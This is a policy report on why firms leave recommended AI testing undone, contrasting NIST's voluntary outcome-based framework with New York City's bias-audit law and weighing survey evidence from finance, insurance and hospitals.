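# Why firms leave recommended AI testing undone: principle-based guidance and prescriptive rules compared

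## Principle-based and prescriptive ways of asking for AI tests

AI testing means examining an AI system's behaviour against stated criteria, before release or during use. Examples include measuring how often a medical model misreads a scan and checking whether a chatbot would help somebody make a weapon. Governments, regulators and standards bodies recommend such tests to the firms that build and buy AI, but mostly in general terms, advising them to carry out "appropriate" validation or monitor their systems "regularly". According to surveys, many firms have matching policies but have not run the tests.

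Firms may leave recommended tests undone because the guidance is vague. A firm told only to test "appropriately" can put the work off, or do something trivial and call it appropriate. On this view, regulators who want tests should name them. This could well be right, but vague guidance also tends to be voluntary, and usually nobody checks whether firms follow it. Either of those facts alone could explain the missing tests. The cause matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because governments are now deciding how precisely to specify the tests they expect from them.

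### What counts as a test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes measurement methods and technical guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sets out tests for each stage of a system's life. For software that ranks job applicants, the builders start at the design stage by checking assumptions, such as whether records of past hires are a sensible guide to who would do the job well. During development they validate the model. At deployment they test it again in the employer's own systems with real users, and check that it complies with the law. After that, someone monitors the system by tracking errors, recalibrating the model and watching for behaviour that did not appear in the laboratory.

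Monitoring is easy to skip, but applicants and jobs change, so a model that ranked people sensibly in January may not do so in November. NIST says AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation", but leaves firms to decide how often.

Tests also differ in what they look for. An accuracy test counts wrong answers, and a bias test compares results between groups of people. In security tests, testers try to make the system misbehave. Data-leakage tests check whether its answers reveal private information. Dangerous-capability tests, which mostly concern frontier developers, check whether someone with bad intentions could use a model to do serious harm.

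Who does the testing also varies. Model validation, a term from banking, means a review of whether a model is sound for its use, done by people independent of those who built it. A firm that buys its AI may run no tests itself and rely on vendor assurance, meaning the supplier's statements or contract terms. NIST warns that the supplier may not be open about how it measured risk, and that its measures may not suit the buyer's use.

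Adoption here means carrying out the recommended test. An employer with a dated table of its hiring software's results for men and women has adopted the test, but a handbook promise of "fair and monitored" hiring software is not enough.

### One demand in three wordings

The loosest way for a public authority to ask employers to check their hiring tools for bias is to say that they should make sure automated tools treat candidates fairly, and test them as appropriate. This is principle-based guidance, which states an aim or a quality to reach and leaves the method to the firm. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare a principle to telling motorists to drive at a reasonable speed, and a rule to setting a limit of 70 miles an hour. Much of the difference is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, but leave firms to work out later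 what a principle requires.

NIST's framework is slightly more definite. It lists outcomes for an organisation to reach, including MEASURE 2.11: "Fairness and bias … are evaluated and results are documented." (The omitted words refer to an earlier step, in which the firm identifies its system's risks.) The firm still has to choose who does the evaluation, what measure to use, how often to evaluate, and how large a difference between groups is too large. NIST left these choices open deliberately. It set out to make the framework "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and it prescribes no level of acceptable risk.

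NIST's *Measure*, a companion page of suggested actions, goes into far more detail without closing these choices. It offers a menu of fairness metrics, among them demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, and advises organisations to define their own acceptable levels of difference. (NIST is revising the framework and will update the page afterwards.)

The choice of metric can decide the result. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, 30 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified, and the tool picks exactly those 80 people. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that the tool selects, and here it shows a wide gap, with 30% of women selected and 50% of men. Equal opportunity compares the share of *qualified* people selected in each group, which is 100% for both, so it shows no gap. An employer who reports either comparison alone has evaluated fairness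 and documented the result, as MEASURE 2.11 describes.

A lawmaker can also name the test. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the arithmetic. The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group: the number of people who move forward, divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group:

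impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so Black women, for example, get their own ratio.

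A prescriptive requirement specifies the test, the measure, the timing or the tester, so that an outsider can see whether the firm met it. New York's rule specifies all four. For example, the tester may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, though. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action on the results of an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In one of the rule's worked examples, an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144 alone, an employer could publish those results and keep using the tool.

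The same example shows that an exact requirement can produce a poor measurement. It includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. That ties them for the highest rate, so their ratio is 1.00. If only two scored above the median, it would be 0.67. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four are 2.4% of the 168 people, so the exception doesn't cover them.

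A formula also fixes what counts as bias. DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes the objection that an audit based solely on impact ratios treats any difference in scores between groups as bias. The tool that picked only qualified applicants would get a 0.6 for women under New York's formula, but whether that shows the tool is biased is disputed. The audit also has no category for disability, which NIST advises organisations to consider.

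Even this rule is vague in places. An employer must normally use real records of the tool's past decisions, and may use test data only when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance. It has set none for test data either, so that best practice can develop. Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum, and the New York rule is best placed near the rules end, with some details closer to the middle.

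### Precision, binding force and verification

New York's rule and NIST's outcome differ in precision, binding force and verification. Precision is how exactly a text sets out what a firm must do. Binding force is whether anyone can penalise a firm for not following the text; voluntary guidance has none. Verification is checking that the test took place, done by someone outside the team concerned, such as a supervisor, an auditor, or a member of the public reading a published result.

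Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) apply a similar scheme to international agreements in *The Concept of Legalization*. They rate agreements on obligation, precision and delegation, which means giving outsiders the authority to interpret and apply the rules, and hold that each can vary independently of the others. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but gives little authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise, and courts have supplied much of its meaning. For AI testing, it matters more whether any outsider checks that the firm ran the test, since a court can have full authority over a rule without ever checking.

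A request for a bias check on a hiring tool can be specific or general, binding or voluntary, and made with or without verification, which gives eight kinds of request. New York City and NIST provide real examples of two kinds, and the examples of the other six are invented.

| | An outsider checks | No outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise, binding** | New York City's yearly audit, with a fixed ratio, an independent auditor and a public summary | A law that demands the same ratio every year but lets the employer do the sum and keep it on file |
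| **Precise, voluntary** | A quality mark that employers may apply for, which an outside laboratory awards after a set test | A trade association's advice to calculate the impact ratio every January |
| **Principle, binding** | A law that demands "adequate" bias testing, with inspectors who read each employer's evidence | The same law with no inspectors and no reports |
| **Principle, voluntary** | A public pledge to test "responsibly", with a yearly outside report on who has done so | NIST's MEASURE 2.11 |

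New York does not fit the left-hand column perfectly. The auditor is independent and the summary is public, but DCWP does not approve auditors, and it invites members of the public to report employers who skip the audit, which works only if someone notices. All three properties are matters of degree, which a table with two settings for each does not show.

Detailed guidance and binding requirements can also appear in different documents. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* is a reference document that gives state agencies practical advice on measuring bias and covers fairness metrics and thresholds. The requirements it helps agencies meet are in other documents, such as an algorithmic impact assessment form, so anyone who read only the guidebook would misjudge how much choice an agency has.

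A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one, as an example from Abbott and colleagues shows. If drivers normally go 50 miles an hour, a limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if that is what they understand by slowly. Precise wording also sets exact limits on what a rule covers. New York's rule applies only where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who weighs the score and an interview equally would seem to fall outside the rule, while a plain instruction to test hiring tools for bias would cover that employer too.

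Vague requirements don't have to be weak, either. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with high-level principles, make them mandatory, and have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. They expect the approach to become more rule-based over time. In the table, their proposal belongs in the cell with the inspectors. It only makes sense if precision and checking can be adjusted separately, since it calls for less precision and more checking.

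### Why the effect of wording is hard to isolate

If firms leave tests undone because the guidance is vague, then making the wording more exact, with nothing else changed, should lead more firms to test. In the table, this is the move from MEASURE 2.11 to the trade association's advice, which is more exact but just as voluntary and unchecked. NIST and New York are in opposite corners of the table and differ in more than wording. If employers under the New York rule turned out to test more, the cause might be the formula, the threat of a penalty, or the public summary, and the comparison with NIST would not show which.

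Regulators do not choose between principles and prescriptive rules at random, because they can prescribe a test only if a usable one exists. NIST reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and lists the difficulty of determining what to test as one way AI differs from ordinary software. Where methods are this immature, an agency may write vaguely because it has nothing exact to write, and firms may test little because they do not know how. Vague wording and missing tests would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Schuett and colleagues' case for starting with principles likewise assumes that many safety practices for frontier AI are still at an early stage.

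Vague guidance also makes it harder to measure whether firms have done the tests. An outsider can ask a New York employer for a ratio and a date. Under "test as appropriate", a manager who skimmed some of the tool's rankings one afternoon can tick "yes" on a questionnaire in good faith. Surveys may therefore overstate the adoption of vague guidance, which would make vagueness look less harmful than it is. Abbott and colleagues found treaty provisions so general that nobody could meaningfully assess compliance with them. They also kept compliance out of their definition of legalization, because including it would have made it impossible to ask whether legalization increases compliance. Likewise, if "binding" came to mean "obeyed", it would be true by definition that binding rules get more AI tests done.

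No single kind of evidence avoids all of these problems. Regulators' surveys can show how large the gap between policy and testing is, but not why the tests are missing. Uptake figures for voluntary frameworks show how widely firms adopt them without penalties or checks, provided that "using" a framework means more than having read it. Interviews and consultation responses reveal more about motives, but they need some discounting because it is more comfortable for a firm to tell a regulator that the guidance was unclear than that it did not want to pay for testing.

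Experiments are the best evidence on the effect of wording alone, because researchers can give one group a vague instruction and another a specific one while holding everything else fixed. But the results are hard to apply to firms, because a volunteer doing a short task is in a very different position from a bank with a compliance department. Theory helps here by showing when exact wording should matter.

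Comparisons between real regimes are messier, and the useful ones come from the less obvious cells of the table. Researchers can look at bank supervision to see whether firms test when a broad principle is enforced, and at weakly enforced exact rules to see whether firms test when the wording is precise but there is little checking. Frontier developers' published test results show what well-funded companies do under promises they largely wrote themselves, and the texts of new laws and agreements show how much of that choice governments have since taken away, at least on paper.

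## What regulators' surveys show firms testing

The clearest figures on the gap between having a policy and running a test come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the central bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The survey, the fourth in a series, came out on 26 October. The regulators received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and others, and 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026).

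Of those 105 firms, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half monitor their systems on an ongoing basis, about half test for data leakage, and about half review their systems periodically. That means about 99 firms have a policy and about 52 monitor, so at least 47 or so have a policy but no ongoing monitoring.

Over nine in ten firms carry out other checks: they have a person sign off on what the AI produces, review systems before launch, and do due diligence on vendors.

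### One regime, very different uptake

All of these firms work under the FCA's general approach to AI. *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP, describes that approach as principles-based and focused on outcomes, with no AI rulebook. The FCA instead relies on existing frameworks, mainly the Consumer Duty (which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers), the regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of the business, and the rules on operational resilience.

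Uptake is above 90% for some testing practices and about 50% for others. If principle-based guidance were enough to stop firms testing, uptake should be low for every practice, so something about the practices themselves must also affect whether firms adopt them.

Firms may leave some testing undone because it takes more work than other recommended measures. A bank that already has a committee for approving new products can add AI systems to the agenda. To test a customer-service assistant for leaks, someone has to plant fake customer records where the assistant can reach them, try many ways of getting it to reveal them, and repeat the test whenever the system changes. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

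Vagueness could still be part of the explanation, because vague wording can be easy to follow for one practice and hard for another. "Review the system before launch" sets a deadline, but "Monitor it regularly" doesn't, so a busy team can put off monitoring without clearly breaking a promise. A defender of prescriptive rules could fairly say that naming an interval would help with the practices that have low figures.

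Some parts of the regime are also more binding than others. Outsourcing and resilience rules that long predate the AI boom keep firms responsible for due diligence on their suppliers. A senior manager who is personally accountable for a business area has good reason to want written sign-off. Vendor checks and human sign-off may be common because these older obligations push firms towards them. If so, the survey is better evidence about the effect of obligations than of the guidance's wording.

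Some missing tests may not be failures either. A leakage test is of little use for a model that never handles confidential data, and a firm that installed its first system in May might not have reached its first periodic review by July. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms rated only about 7% of their systems as high in materiality, meaning that a lot of money, many customers or an important decision depends on them. A bank might reasonably monitor its credit model closely and not monitor a tool that summarises meetings.

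### How much to trust the figure of one half

The percentages count firms, not systems. A firm that monitors one system out of fifty might tick the same box as a firm that monitors all fifty. Wraight also reports that almost half of the firms had ten or fewer systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of the total. Only half of firms report monitoring, but a large part of British financial AI is still monitored if those ten firms monitor all their systems. If they monitor none, at least 43% of the systems in the survey are unmonitored.

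Firms chose whether to answer the survey, which is a bigger problem than the small sample. If the regulators had picked 105 firms at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, too small to account for a gap of more than forty points. Instead, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) encouraged all firms to complete the survey before it closed on 31 July. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, and those that volunteered for a long questionnaire about AI governance probably have somebody in charge of it. The regulators themselves present the results as evidence about the participating firms rather than the whole industry.

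Respondents also reported their own conduct to the bodies that supervise them, which gives a compliance officer good reason to count a borderline case as a "yes". The regulators published the 2024 results in anonymised form, but they thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for helping with the process.

Both biases push the figures up, so for British finance as a whole, one half is more likely to be too high than too low. The same is true of the 94%, although a policy is easier to verify than a habit of monitoring because the respondent can open the document.

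### Why the 2024 survey looks better

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition, drew on 118 responses. Among firms using AI, 82% had an AI framework, principles, guidelines or best practice, and 84% had someone accountable for the framework. The regulators listed 16 such governance measures, and over half of the firms reported nine or more.

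When the regulators asked in 2024 about metrics for monitoring how well models work, 88% of firms using AI reported accuracy and related measures, and 72% reported robustness and stability. Two years later, only about half of firms reported ongoing monitoring.

The regulators asked a different question, so it is very unlikely that a third of the industry switched its monitoring off. A firm that measured accuracy once, before launch, can truthfully name accuracy as its metric, but "ongoing monitoring" requires it to keep measuring. The regulators also caution against comparing the editions directly, because both the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

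The technology also changed in a way that makes monitoring harder. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, with 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, and banks use it for jobs such as spotting fraud. Suppose a fraud model flags 100 payments, 60 of which are fraudulent, and misses another 20 frauds. It has caught 60 of 80 frauds, or 75%, and 60% of its alarms were right. The bank can recalculate both percentages every month as customers confirm or dispute payments.

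In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools, made up 17% of uses. By 2026, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories are not identical, but the shift is large. A tool that drafts customer letters has no confirmed right answer to compare its output with, so the firm must first decide what counts as a bad letter and then have people or another model look for bad letters. A firm could therefore apply the same principle as diligently as before and still have less monitoring to report.

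The 2024 survey also has a little evidence on clarity. The regulators asked how various rules constrained firms' use of AI. For the Consumer Duty, 23% of firms cited a high regulatory burden and 13% a lack of clarity. For data protection, 33% cited the burden. These answers concern using AI, not testing it, so they can't show why firms leave tests undone, but they suggest that unclear wording was not these firms' main concern.

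### Systems that firms buy

Testing is weakest where firms depend on outside vendors. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the high-materiality systems they had built in-house, compared with 24% for third-party ones. Wraight reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for the third-party systems. Since 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%, some firms must have given both answers.

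More than nine in ten firms carry out vendor due diligence, yet most of them lack deep knowledge of what they bought. Their due diligence may consist of reading the supplier's documents and negotiating a warranty. That is worth doing, but it doesn't test the system and shouldn't count as adoption of recommended testing.

A firm can test a model without knowing how it works inside, though. A lender, for example, can run a thousand of its past applications through a credit model it bought and compare the results with what happened to the loans. The survey figures show that firms often don't understand third-party systems and rely on the supplier's assurances, but not how many firms ran a test like this anyway.

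Third-party systems rose from 17% of reported AI uses in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Their share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53% between 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because of third-party models.

In 2026, 54% of respondents reported difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, making it the most common governance difficulty. (The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, issues such principles for banks.) And 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. More exact guidance would not fully solve this, because a rule that says "test for leakage every quarter" doesn't give the buyer access to the system. It might still give buyers some leverage, since a supplier who wants to sell to banks would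 have to let them run the test.

Direct supervision of suppliers doesn't yet close this gap either. The Treasury has designated four technology companies, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, as critical to the financial system, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. According to Wraight, that oversight covers only resilience, meaning whether the service stays up. A credit model could therefore run reliably on one of these companies' servers and still misjudge applicants.

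### The FCA's own examples

On 19 October 2026, a week before the survey results, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. It drew the examples from its supervision of firms, talks with industry, and its AI Lab, which includes a scheme called AI Live Testing and a sandbox for experiments.

LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms liked the FCA's promise not to write AI-specific rules but struggled to work out how the existing rules apply to new uses. At the start of the year, a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. The paper covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

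The main complaint about testing concerns what happens after launch. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reprinted a press alert that summed up the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the dependence on suppliers. Monitoring and supplier dependence are also the two weak spots in the survey. This agreement is useful because the FCA had also seen some of the firms through its supervisory work, so it did not have to rely on what they reported in a form.

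It is less certain how common the failings are. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement. But that count covers every kind of failing, from a missing document to an untested model, so it can't be used to work out what share of firms test their AI.

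Examples of good practice are more precise than a principle without being a new rule. The survey closed in July, before the paper appeared, so it provides a baseline for measuring the examples' effect. However, the Latham analysis says scrutiny of firms' AI use is also set to increase, and advises firms to compare their systems with the examples and be ready to show evidence. If the next survey finds that three quarters of firms monitor their AI, nobody will be able to tell whether the examples made the task clearer or the prospect of an inspection made it urgent.

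### Insurers, banks and hospitals elsewhere

Surveys outside Britain use different questions and samples, so their percentages can't be compared directly. They are still useful for checking whether the British pattern appears elsewhere.

US state insurance commissioners, working together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), surveyed car, home and life insurers first, and then, in 2025, 93 health insurers in 16 states. Of the health insurers, 84% were using AI or machine learning, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. The NAIC had issued a model bulletin in 2023 telling insurers to govern their AI. The bulletin mentions testing for unfair discrimination but sets no metric or pass mark. Roughly two thirds of health insurers therefore reported regular bias tests under general guidance, which suggests that some firms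 do act on principles, though adoption is far from complete.

India's figures are much lower. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI* committee report (2025), on the responsible use of AI in finance, includes a survey of 612 banks and other lenders. Only 127, about 21%, were using or developing AI. Of these 127 firms, 35% checked for bias and fairness, mostly during development. Only 21% monitored for data drift, when the data a model receives stops resembling the data it was trained on, and 14% monitored performance in real time. As in Britain, firms were more likely to check a system before launch than to monitor it afterwards.

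The Indian survey matches the British one less closely on human oversight. Only 28% of the Indian firms using AI kept a person involved in the system's decisions, whereas human sign-off is almost universal in the British survey. If human checks were common just because they are cheap, they should be common in India too. The Indian sample includes many small lenders, and many of the British respondents volunteered, so the difference may reflect which firms answered. It could also reflect Britain's rules that hold managers personally accountable.

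Australia's markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), took an early look at the problem in its report 798, *Beware the gap* (2024). ASIC reviewed 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms and collected information on 624 uses of AI, so it could look at individual systems as well as firms. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. The finding is now dated and the sample was tiny, but it suggests that firms then lacked policies as well as tests, and that policies are easier to fix than tests.

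Hospitals are a useful comparison because many buy their predictive models, for instance to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey by the hospitals' trade association. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

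Local checks matter because a model that learned from patients in one city may do badly in another, where people are older or doctors record symptoms differently. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had built models of their own or had healthier finances, which suggests that skills and money affect whether the checks get done. A poor rural hospital may lack the statistician that a rich teaching hospital has to act on the same vague guidance.

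### A rise without a new rule

ACA Group, a consultancy that sells compliance services to investment firms, surveys compliance officers with their professional body, the National Society of Compliance Professionals. The share reporting a formal programme for testing AI tools rose from 18% in the 2024 edition to 38% in the November 2026 edition. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that vague wording is why firms leave testing undone.

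Testing programmes became about twice as common in two years, and a prescriptive rule probably doesn't explain the increase. The main candidate was a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, which the SEC withdrew in June 2025. But SEC examiners listed AI among the subjects they planned to look at, and a firm expecting their questions might well set up a testing programme before the regulator specifies what to test.

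ACA has a commercial interest in showing that firms still have work to do, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the rise. More serious concerns are that the mix of respondents may have changed and that "formal testing programme" could mean either a team with a budget or a paragraph in the compliance manual. Firms were also using far more AI in 2026 than in 2024, so some of the increase may come from firms that previously had nothing to test. Even so, a rise of 20 points suggests that testing can become much more common while the wording of guidance stays general.

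None of these surveys has a comparison group of similar firms under a rule that names the test, so regulators can't use them to estimate the effect of prescriptive wording. Comparing countries might be a substitute, but most financial authorities lack the data. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that only 24% of the authorities it surveyed collect data on how far their industry has adopted AI. The rest would have to find out which firms use AI before they could ask which of them test it.

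## How widely NIST's voluntary frameworks are used, and what use means

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the firms that say they use it really do. Figures on its uptake should therefore come close to showing what general guidance achieves on its own, although the framework's design lets a firm truthfully say it uses the framework without having tested anything.

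### Seventy-two outcomes

The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers working out what a system is for and what could go wrong with it. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results, including whether it releases the system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and states each subcategory as an outcome for the organisation to reach. Measure has 22 of the 72, including the fairness outcome, MEASURE 2.11.

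Suppose an energy company wants to apply the framework to a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. These are some of the testing outcomes in the framework and the choices the company would still have to make.

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.3 | It measures performance in conditions similar to real use | Which measure to use, whether to use numbers at all, and what result is good enough |
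| MEASURE 2.4 | It monitors the system in production | What to watch, how often, and what would count as a problem |
| MEASURE 2.5 | It demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable | Which test demonstrates this, and who has to be convinced |
| MEASURE 2.6 | It evaluates safety regularly and keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance | The interval and the tolerance |
| MEASURE 2.7 | It evaluates and documents security and resilience | Which attacks to try, who tries them, and how many may succeed |
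| MEASURE 2.10 | It examines and documents privacy risk | Whether to try extracting customers' data or just review the design on paper |

MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark, but under MAP 1.5 the company sets its own risk tolerance. If a test shows that the chatbot misstates one bill in 500, that result satisfies MEASURE 2.6 at a company that tolerates one error in 50 but not at a company that tolerates only one in 5,000.

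NIST is a little firmer about who does the work. MEASURE 1.3 calls for independent assessors, "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", or both. That excludes the people who built the chatbot, but an engineer from the next team would qualify. MEASURE 2.1 is firmer still because it calls for the company to document its test sets, metrics and tools, and an outsider could ask for that document to check whether it exists.

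A company can also leave tests out and stay within the framework. Under MEASURE 1.1, it documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some organisations may choose only certain categories and subcategories. The energy company could work through all 19 Govern subcategories, appoint a committee, train its staff, and describe itself as a user of the framework before anyone had tested the chatbot.

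### What the later documents add

NIST has since written profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers systems that produce text, images and other content, across all industries. With this profile, a company no longer has to work out for itself which risks are specific to chatbots. It still has to decide how much risk is too much, because NIST bases a profile on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of whoever uses it.

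Newer drafts are more specific about some subjects. NIST's preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence, and again organises its advice by outcomes. A planned set of "control overlays" would be more specific still, adapting NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a secondary summary, describes the overlays as the first attempt at specific controls that organisations could implement. Both projects are about security, so neither would cover how the energy company could check its chatbot for wrong answers.

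AI Era reports that in March 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-4, which maps the gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release. NIST AI 800-4 divides monitoring into six categories and identifies human factors, meaning how people interact with the system, as the biggest gap. NIST is still working out what monitoring is missing, which helps explain why MEASURE 2.4 is so open-ended.

Industry groups can also add detail. Rubinlake's *AI Risk Governance Frameworks Adopter* lists a financial services version, released in February 2026, with 230 control objectives, more than three times as many items as NIST's own list. A longer list makes it harder to overlook a subject, but objectives are still aims, and having more of them doesn't necessarily mean that each one specifies a test precisely.

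### One in three names it as an influence

The best current figure on uptake comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It reports that 33% of organisations named NIST's framework as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI. Europe's data protection law came top with 60%, followed by the EU AI Act with 43% and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with 36%. Organisations could name several influences, and 12% named none.

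The consulting firm McKinsey ran the survey with Stanford. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. The sample excludes China. For a random sample of this size, sampling error alone would put the figure between about 29% and 37%. But people who work on AI governance are more likely than most to have heard of a governance framework, so the share among all companies is probably lower. The survey can't show a trend because the NIST framework was a new option in this edition.

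IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), an earlier survey by an association of privacy professionals and the accounting firm EY, found a higher figure: 42% "utilize" the framework to manage AI risk. This seems odd, since using a framework is a stronger claim than being influenced by one, and NIST had published it only in 2023. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show that a fifth of the users have since stopped using it.

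Differences like that can change a figure a lot, even on a simpler question such as whether an organisation has an AI policy. ISACA (2026), an association of IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals, and 38% reported a formal AI policy. MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025) gives a figure of 75% for usage policies. That survey had 351 participants, recruited partly through the newsletters of the two companies behind it, according to Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025). Since surveys can differ this much on whether a policy exists, a nine-point difference in "using" a framework doesn't mean very much.

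### Influence, mapping and testing

At the energy company, "influence" might mean that the head of compliance read the framework before drafting the AI policy. That is a real influence and may have improved the policy, but a respondent needs nothing more to be counted in Stanford's 33%.

Mapping takes more work. A company lists the subcategories in a spreadsheet and writes next to each one the policy or procedure that covers it. Rubinlake gives the example of Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments. Workday matched the framework to its existing controls, based its risk evaluation on NIST's categories, and separated the reporting lines of its AI developers from those of its governance teams. Blank rows in the spreadsheet show where a company has no procedure. But a company can fill in a row without having run the test. The energy company might fill the row for MEASURE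 2.10 with a privacy policy written years before it had a chatbot.

Running the tests leaves different evidence: a date, a method, a result, and usually some wrong answers. Here, adoption means running the tests, which neither the Stanford nor the IAPP figure measures.

In the Stanford survey, only 22% of organisations said they were actively mitigating risks to equity and fairness. Even if all of them had also named the NIST framework, a third of the organisations that named it would still have reported no active work on this subject, to which NIST gives its own subcategory. An organisation can therefore name the framework while doing little about one of its main subjects. The comparison is rough, because some of these organisations may use AI only to schedule maintenance, and one that tested for bias and found none would have nothing to mitigate.

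Managers seem to know that having a framework doesn't mean it works. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* reports a survey of 500 senior leaders at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Nearly nine in ten had a formal governance framework of some kind, but about one in five said it worked.

Organisations can also test their AI without using NIST's framework. A bank, for example, may validate its models because its supervisor requires it. So the share of organisations that test could be higher or lower than the 33% that say the framework influenced them. The framework probably isn't the direct reason for any testing by the other two thirds, but it may influence them indirectly, because NIST's ideas also reach firms through consultants, customers' contracts and other standards.

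### The Fortune 500 figure

A much more impressive claim in circulation is that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted the framework. No primary source supports it. The page cited for it, SentinelOne's *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?*, is an explainer from a security software company and gives no adoption percentage. It calls the framework "the most widely adopted AI governance standard in the US" without citing a source.

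The explainer also describes NIST's AI framework carelessly. It advises readers to find their starting point on the framework's four "Implementation Tiers", which are actually part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

The 40 to 60% range could be right. IAPP's 42% falls inside it, and very large American companies might be keener on an American framework than the average respondent to a global survey. But the range implies 200 to 300 named companies, and somebody would have had to ask them, or at least go through their annual reports, and define what counted as adoption. The figure shouldn't be used until somebody produces that work.

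### Eight years of trying to count

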